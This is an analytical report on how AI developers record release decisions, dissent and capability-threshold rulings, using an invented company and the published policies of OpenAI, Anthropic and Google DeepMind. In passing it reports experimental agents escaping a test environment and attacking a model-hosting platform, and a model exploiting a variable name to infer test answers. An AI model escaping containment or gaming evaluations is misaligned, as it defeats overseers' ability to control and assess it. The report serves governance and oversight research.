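# Internal Deliberation Records and Recorded Dissent Behind AI Deployment Decisions

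## The records behind an AI release decision and who might review them

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a safety report. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, call theirs system cards. The report gives test results and the company's reasons for thinking the release acceptably safe. Before it appears, people inside the company have argued over the results, decided whether the model is dangerous in some defined way, raised objections, exchanged many messages and approved the release. Much of this is in writing, and nearly all of that record stays inside the company. Outside organisations have begun to check developers' safety claims, and people disagree about whether these organisations should also see the internal record.

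In this report, a deployment decision is a developer's decision to release a model to the public, to selected customers or for use inside the company. A safety argument is the reasoning and evidence the developer offers for calling the deployment acceptably safe. A safety case is a structured, written safety argument that breaks one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The deliberation record is whatever people wrote while making the decision. A reviewer is a person or body that examines the developer's safety claims but takes no part in the decision.

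### An invented release

Merrow Labs and everything about it are fictitious. The company wants to release a model, Merrow 4. Its policy contains a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. For biology the threshold is a score of 65 per cent on a test of how much the model helps an untrained person with dangerous laboratory work. The release leaves this file behind:

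| Date | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Message from the sales team | A large customer has a contract for access from 17 March. |
| 2 March | Test results | First run: 58 per cent. Second run, with more carefully written prompts: 67 per cent. |
| 4 March | First draft of the safety report | "We cannot rule out that Merrow 4 has reached the threshold." |
| 6 March | Second draft | After a margin comment from the head of product: "Merrow 4 does not reach the threshold." The second run is now in an appendix. |
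| 9 March | Safety committee minutes | Five members discuss both runs and vote four to one that the model is below the threshold. They ask for a filter on biology questions anyway. |
| 10 March | Objection from the test lead, who voted against | People who want to misuse the model will write careful prompts too, so 67 is the score that counts. |
| 11 March | Reply from the committee chair | The prompts in the second run contained hints that a novice would not think of. A third run would take three weeks. |
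| 12 and 13 March | Approvals | The chief executive approves on the 12th. The head of security approves on the 13th, provided that the filter works. |
| 16 March | Final safety report | The appendix has gone. |
| 17 March | Launch | |

Customers and journalists read that Merrow 4 scored below the company's biology threshold and that Merrow has added a filter as a precaution. The chair may well have been right about the hints, but nobody outside the company can tell that there was a second run, that the person who ran the tests voted against the ruling, or that the chief executive approved the release four days before anyone had finished the report. A safety argument is post hoc if its writers assemble it after the decision it supposedly justifies. It isn't obvious whether Merrow's counts, since the committee had the reasoning on the 9th and only the text came late.

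### Five kinds of record

Committee minutes record who attended, which papers they had and what they decided. A reviewer would learn from Merrow's minutes that the second run reached the committee, but couldn't tell from the published report whether the committee had weighed a result and set it aside or never seen it. One weakness of minutes is that somebody writes them up afterwards and the chair can usually correct them. They matter most where the people change. In 2025 OpenAI gathered its safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates on one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A new chair may have little besides the minutes to explain the previous chair's decisions.

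A sign-off chain is the ordered list of people or bodies who must approve a release, with what each approved and when. Developers sometimes make promises about that order. In a version of its policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promised that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would share any decision to deploy with the board and with a separate trust "before moving forward". An outsider needs dates to check that this happened in the promised order. Chains also contain conditions, such as the one from Merrow's head of security, and published reports seldom state whether anyone later checked that the filter worked.

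Recorded dissent is an objection written down with its reasons and the answer it received. The answer deserves as close a reading as the objection. The chair at Merrow made one point about evidence (the hints) and one about the calendar (three weeks), and a reviewer would want to know which of them settled the matter. A file with no dissent is harder to interpret, because it may mean that everyone agreed or that people kept their objections to themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, points to research on close-knit teams whose members censor their own doubts, and to commercial pressure on safety staff to sign off early.

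The threshold determination is the developer's formal ruling on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Published reports often include the ruling, but Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders rarely get the precise conditions of a test or any way to know whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. The internal version would include both of Merrow's scores, the reason for preferring one of them, and the names of the people who chose it.

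Drafts and messages are the largest and least organized category. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists approval emails, request tickets, decision logs and escalation threads, in which staff take a problem to more senior people. A reviewer would find only in these records that the wording changed between 4 and 6 March, and who prompted the change. They are also the easiest records to misread, because people joke and think aloud in messages, then settle things in person. The sales team's message proves that there was a deadline, but not that the committee gave in to it.

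### Who might read them

In-house auditors work for the developer but outside the teams that build and sell the model. They can usually see confidential papers without a special agreement and ask the author in person what a sentence meant. But the developer sets their pay, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

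Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that a developer gives access on agreed terms. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four research groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a company post saying that they receive saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Nearly all of this is evidence about the models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.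 A follow-on study that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 may come closest, as it would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

Regulators can demand records that evaluators have to ask for. So far, the reports they routinely require are ones that developers write for the purpose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public system cards from the private periodic reports required under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Investigators can go further. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena over an incident in July, when the company's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face,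 a platform that hosts AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI employees had made safety decisions at each step, from how to supervise an unreleased model to how quickly to resume testing.

Courts review the records late, after somebody alleges harm, but they can order both sides to produce documents. California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the case is still at the stage of allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stressed. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, and the company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. A claim about internal culture is very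 hard to prove or rebut from a system card, so lawyers on both sides would have reason to want the minutes and messages.

Shareholders have more limited access. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes, and shareholders can sue directors who fail in their duties. These rights matter more if the big developers list on a stock exchange, which Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* treats as a real possibility.

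The public sees system cards, leaks and whatever other readers of the records are free to disclose. Evaluators cannot always disclose much. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and reported that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside teams would publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports.

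### Three answers

Some people think reviewers should see the whole record, and Brundage and colleagues come closest to this view. At the second of their four audit levels, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff about how decisions happen in practice. At the third, auditors may examine any decision and have continuous access to internal communications about safety. Auditors would keep the material confidential, and the public would get their conclusions. The reasoning is that a reviewer who doesn't know who produced a document, or what incentives the writer had, can't judge how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues admit that the third level looks very difficult today, and the volume of material is also a problem. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research,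 investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to their report, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

On a second view, reviewers should judge only the finished argument. The evidence either supports the claim that a model is safe enough or it doesn't, and a committee can reach the right answer for bad reasons. A reviewer with a few weeks would do better to rerun Merrow's test than to read its emails. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) fits this approach because it presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well safeguards work. But if the finished argument leaves out a second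 run, nobody can ask about it unless rerunning the test happens to reveal the same gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's written case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to work secretly against its developers. It calls for developers to provide evidence that a safety case informed real decisions and was more than "a compliance deliverable", which would have to come from outside the case.

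The third answer is that internal debate should stay private so that it stays frank. The worry is that people say or write less than they think when others may later read it, which is known as the chilling effect. If the test lead at Merrow expects a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer to go through her objection, she may raise it by telephone or not at all. Reviewers then find no objection on file, and the committee loses a written argument that it needed. Central banks and hospitals made this case long before AI developers had safety committees. In the nearest episode within AI, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and they wrote that the company's communications about it had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on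 sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Even on the researchers' account, people were silenced by their employer, not by the prospect of outside readers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues in the opposite direction. It proposes that committees which decide to withhold dangerous research should sign their decisions by name, and in the weightiest cases keep minutes, because naming "creates a reputational surface that incentivises the committee to reason carefully". Both effects could occur in the same company. At Merrow, named and reviewable minutes might become longer and better argued while the test lead never writes her one-page objection.

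## Who signs off on an AI release and what each step leaves in writing

A reviewer can only find a file like Merrow's at a real developer if somebody there had to write it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on handling their most dangerous models that includes an approval process. These policies are good evidence of which records ought to exist but weaker evidence of which do, because the companies mostly police themselves. The policies also change often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a reviewer has to start with the version in force on the day of the release.

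### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

The first step is to decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, some agents that only staff will use, and large changes to an existing model. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI set up the group in the first draft of the framework in December 2023, and its members are leaders from different parts of the company.

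Staff then run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report, which has to include the results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. At Merrow, the second test run would belong in this report, although the people compiling it would have some freedom to decide what counts as noteworthy.

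For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and the report's limitations. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose different release conditions. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

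The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the last word within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". That clause sensibly prevents an advisory committee from holding up a release indefinitely, but it also permits a release with no recommendation on file.

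The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. OpenAI announced that it would become an independent committee under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Among the three developers' approval rules, only OpenAI's explicitly grant a power to reverse decisions. OpenAI sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision, so a reversal could easily come after the launch.

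OpenAI addresses internal records in one sentence, promising to "document relevant reports made to the SAG and of SAG's decision and reasoning" (SAG is the Safety Advisory Group). A reviewer could learn a lot from these records, but the promise doesn't require anyone to record votes, dissenting members' arguments, or leadership's reasons for rejecting the group's advice. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI is supposed to publish the test results and its reasoning for the decision, but may redact or summarise them.

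OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that its older framework remained the foundation, and the new one refers readers back to it for the details of who approves a release. Under the new framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, together with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions could be very useful to a reviewer because they commit the company in advance to what would change its mind. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but OpenAI doesn't promise to state in it where the final decision departed from them. A reviewer could also ask the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees these risks for European purposes and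 whose papers might contain questions that the American board never raised.

### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July version (Anthropic, 2026), the central document is the Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models together, along with some that only staff use. Individual releases still get system cards. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it also publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

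Internal experts draft the Risk Report. Anthropic then asks other staff to look for "potential methodological weaknesses, analytical gaps, or areas requiring additional evidence", and usually consults trusted outsiders. The report and the staff criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Once they have approved the report, they "promptly share their decision(s), the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

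Of the three developers, Anthropic has the clearest written route for disagreement to reach the board. If the test lead at Merrow had worked under Anthropic's rules, her objection would have counted as internal feedback, and the board would have received it with the finished report. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether the board gets the comments in full or in summary, and nobody has to answer them individually.

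Anthropic also used to promise, in the passage quoted above, that it would tell the board and the trust before a deployment went ahead. It now tells them after the two executives have approved the Risk Report. The comparison is inexact, because the earlier promise covered individual deployments and the current one covers a periodic report. Even so, the current policy does not assure directors that they will see the criticism before a release is decided.

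The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given what other companies' models already make possible. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), discusses the provision and describes the Risk Reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. The extra approval seems well aimed, because a company under commercial pressure will find it attractive to argue that its rivals would go ahead anyway. But the policy doesn't name who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the comparison with rivals ran through an early draft and shrank to a paragraph in the final one, the directors might not be asked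 to approve the release, and only the drafts would show that the comparison had been cut down.

Anthropic shares its reports with more of its staff than OpenAI promises to. At least 200 employees get the complete Risk Report, and everyone with regular security clearance gets a lightly redacted copy. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were due to see the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and to information too sensitive to circulate so widely. The public version has more redactions, and the company discloses each one.

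Anthropic must commission an external review only when a Risk Report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, and since April 2026 it has also had to approve the reviewer. The reviewer receives an almost complete Risk Report and may publish criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. The policy doesn't entitle the reviewer to the internal feedback, so the reviewer may not see the staff objections that the board sees.

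About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would presumably need dated approvals and proof of what went to the board, but the policy does not list the records the reviewer will receive.

In the October 2024 entry of its online policy history, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An internal Capability Report had already disclosed the weakness in the tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may be right. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

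### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least specific of the three about who does what. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company tests it against its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and against a lower set of levels added in April 2026. If the model reaches a level in either set, staff build safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If it reaches a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case.

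An external release can then go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The same rule applies to high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. The approval rules don't identify this function, but it may well be DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases according to Google's annual report on responsible AI (Google, 2026).

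Google's governance section is one paragraph long. Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". The section omits who sits on the deciding body, who advises it, whether it votes, and who could overrule it. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

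A public policy doesn't have to include a company's internal rules, and a company of Google's size probably has detailed ones. The safety case is also useful to a reviewer because staff must send a new version back to the governance function if later events force a material change, which should leave a series of versions to compare. But a safety case records only the finished argument, and an outsider who doesn't know which body accepted it wouldn't know whose minutes to request.

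Google aims to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that the company hasn't dealt with. It may also give them test results and plans for reducing the risk. This information would describe the model and its safeguards but wouldn't show how the company reached its decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
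|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and date | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
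| Who can reverse it | The board | No stated power of reversal; board and trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Not named |
| What staff must write | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report; the group's decision and reasoning; a justification for accepting the risk | Risk Report, including why benefits justify the risks | Assessment of remaining risk; safety case at a critical level |
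| Disagreement | No rule on recording dissent within the group | Internal feedback goes to the board and trust | "Escalation procedures", without detail |
| What staff may read | A summary, on request | Full Risk Report for at least 200; lightly redacted copy for regular-clearance staff | Not stated |
| What the board may read | Briefings, and any reports it asks for | The decision, the Risk Report and the feedback, after approval | Not stated |
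| What outsiders may read | Published results and reasoning, possibly redacted | Redacted Risk Report; nearly full text for external reviewers, in some cases | Some information for governments, in serious cases |

### Where the chain can break

The decision that the process doesn't apply to a release is the least visible, because a reviewer who asks only for approval files would miss any release that never had one. Google can skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic's separate analysis of a new model depends on a finding that the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI's promise to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions presumably covers the group's rulings on doubtful cases, but Anthropic and Google state no matching rule for theirs.

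Another weak point is that OpenAI's leadership doesn't have to answer its advisers in writing. The advisers must put their reasoning in writing, and the company publishes its own reasoning for major releases. If the advisers recommended a month's delay and leadership released the model anyway, their reasons would be on file and a system card would explain why the release was acceptable, but nobody would have to write a reply to them. Anyone with both documents could work out that they conflict, but a reader with only the system card would have no reason to suspect it.

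A committee's record can also omit a disagreement among its members. Merrow's minutes record a four-to-one vote. Under OpenAI's rules, the chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a compliant record of "SAG's decision and reasoning" could contain only the chair's reasoning. The objector would still have the company's channel for raising concerns, though it is for possible breaches of the policy or problems with how OpenAI applies it. Merrow's test lead thought the committee had misread the evidence, and she wasn't alleging a breach.

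When Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, its policy requires the next report to discuss "how these decisions were made and whether they appear reasonable" in light of what the company has learned since. Few companies offer to review their own decisions in public, and the review should be useful. But people writing months later will know how things turned out, so a reviewer would need records from the time of the decision to check their account. The policy doesn't describe what those records should contain.

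OpenAI has a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly. The Safety Advisory Group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. This is surely the right way to handle an emergency, but people are also most likely to settle things on a call in those conditions. The framework has no special rule about writing up the discussion afterwards, so urgent decisions may leave a weaker written record than ordinary ones.

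### OpenAI's Astra finding in August 2026

One recent finding shows how these records would help to test a company's account of itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, describes internal tests of Astra, a model the company hadn't yet released. Results from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led OpenAI to "conclude last night that we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Developers rarely give the exact date of a finding that a model may have crossed a threshold, and OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing this one the next day.

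Under the 2025 framework, a Critical finding in cybersecurity means that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", but OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 governance framework that, out of caution, it had treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. So there ought to be a written record from early August of either a halt or the reason this finding didn't call for one.

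Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Astra evidence, the attack on Hugging Face and rapid progress in its internal research had together added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. It is plausible that the tests changed what OpenAI did, but also that OpenAI would have tightened its safeguards without them, since the Hugging Face attack was only weeks old. The public posts don't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI cites the tests and the attack together.

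The internal file might show how the decision was made. The Capabilities Report would show when the results arrived and how strong they were. The Safety Advisory Group's record for 6 August would show who took part, what they recommended and whether anyone thought the finding too cautious or not cautious enough. A reviewer would also want leadership's response and the briefing to the board's committee, to see whether the company did everything the group asked for.

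The most useful document would be Astra's development and release schedule from before the tests. If OpenAI had already slowed the work in July, the tests can't have caused the slowdown. If the schedule stayed the same until 6 August and changed on the 7th, with a reference to the Capabilities Report, the company's account would be hard to dispute. OpenAI's framework provides for a record of the report and of the group's reasoning, but has no rule about keeping replaced schedules.

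## How developers decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Staff turn a sentence in a policy into tests, choose which scores would cause concern, decide how hard to try to elicit the capability, and weigh results that rarely all agree. Someone then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Most of the discretion lies in the steps between the policy and the final decision, which published decisions tend to describe only briefly.

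### From a policy sentence to a test score

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model defines the threshold as the ability to "fully automate" the job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic takes "fully" to require competence over long, ambiguous projects. On a looser reading, Opus 4.6 might have crossed the threshold, since several staff thought it already had enough "raw power" for junior work, and with some close guidance it sometimes finished a junior colleague's week of work in less than a day.

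Testing whether a model could replace a researcher is hard, so Anthropic used proxies called rule-out tests. A model that fails them is presumably too weak to replace a researcher, but passing them is much less conclusive. By February, Opus 4.6 was passing most of them. It scored 0.6124 on one set of research tasks, above the 0.6 threshold for closer scrutiny. Its predecessor had already scored 0.604.

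Scores also depend on how much help testers give the model. Merrow's committee argued over two runs with different prompts, and Anthropic had a similar pair of results. In one test, Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard supporting software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. It concluded that current tooling was probably limiting the model, so developers also have to judge how much tooling to allow for.

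OpenAI faced a similar problem with a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63 per cent, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80 per cent. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and its score rises to 90 per cent if each refusal counts as a success. OpenAI cautiously used the higher figure and treats Astra as High in biology.

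A developer can also change the warning level between models. In one Anthropic trial, experts with PhD-level training used the model being tested to write a procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 errors would have been an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered that level to 1.8, saying this better represented the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect the ruling. It could affect later ones, because an average of three errors would have raised an alarm under the old level but would not under the new one.

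### Anthropic's staff surveys

Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic based its decision on research automation mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of better tooling would more likely than not make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

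Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It had some reason to, because several of them had also given answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its summary gives the result as 0 of 16. The same document includes the original split and the follow-up, so a careful reader can trace the change from five to zero.

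Anthropic also used discretion in choosing whom to survey. Its earlier surveys had focused on its heaviest users of Claude, but this one deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but that lighter users may not know what the model can do. The wider group gave lower estimates of how much the model sped up their work.

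Critics objected more to the method than to the decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the decision to go ahead based on an employee survey with "Yikes", though he thought every other developer's system was worse. In the second part of his review, he called the release correct but said the process was breaking down.

The most detailed criticism came from the evaluation group METR, which had seen the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a later Anthropic report that relied on the same survey. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. The form named the threshold in its title and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input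 to the decision, and the table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work, which it had studied in earlier experiments.

METR thought the one-sided follow-up might have nudged people towards reassuring answers, since it's harder to hold to an alarming view in conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think people were strongly pressured. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it inaccurate to write that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

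METR nonetheless agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. It based this mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed about the risk.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the results: of 18 participants, one thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall with clarification. The questions and samples may differ, but the stronger model drew about as many worrying first answers as Opus 4.6 had, which suggests that a survey this small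 can't detect much. The results were consistent with Mythos falling short of a junior researcher, but Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that they didn't rule out that it had become one.

A weak ruling can also carry over to later models. When Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, it concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk therefore remained low. This is a reasonable shortcut, but any weakness in the Mythos Preview ruling also weakens the Opus 4.8 ruling.

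### OpenAI's ruling on Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, though OpenAI doesn't specify how many. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

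When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, it described its evaluations as preliminary. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

In early testing, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra was partly remembering published flaws, so the score was weaker evidence than it looked. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one it recalled from 2024. Staff then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than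 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack real software. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of a browser's protections, but the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

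An outside security company, Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone could have made a decent case from these results that Astra fell short. The successes OpenAI describes in detail are against one browser and one operating system, which is thin evidence for "many".

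OpenAI ruled the other way and accepted some drawbacks. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake. But OpenAI announced the ruling two days before launch, along with its view that the safeguards were sufficient, so by then the designation did not prevent release.

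Anthropic and OpenAI handled uncertainty about thresholds differently. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" but determined that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI had the same kind of doubt about Astra and therefore acted as though the model might be above the threshold. The practical difference was smaller, because a finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have changed Anthropic's safeguards little. It would have required a security standard that Anthropic already applied to the model and a written case on the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic chose to prepare a report of that kind anyway.

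### Why developers want room for judgement

Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4.6 ruling "required careful judgment" and that future rulings may depend more on expert opinion, as those on biological weapons already do. The Astra tests show how using a fixed score instead could go wrong. A rule tied to ExploitBench would have relied on a score inflated by memory. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of Astra used a variable name containing "single_true" to work out how many correct answers to expect. Developers would make worse rulings if they couldn't discard a broken test.

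Sixteen people with different jobs are also likely to disagree when they forecast what a model could do with tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic set no pass mark for its survey, but it would expect a model that had crossed the threshold to draw many yes answers from staff in most or all areas of its research, and five out of sixteen is some way short of that. This is a good defence of the ruling and a good reason to report the answers as a split, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, when asking a few of the other eleven people what they had meant would have taken very little effort.

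Developers can also acknowledge doubts about these decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", in a passage reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*.

### What a reviewer would learn from the working papers

Both companies publish enough for outsiders to see some near misses, including the result of 0.6124 against a cutoff of 0.6. Outsiders can't see others because developers sometimes mention a test but withhold the result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained about this in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro and, to a lesser degree, in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5.

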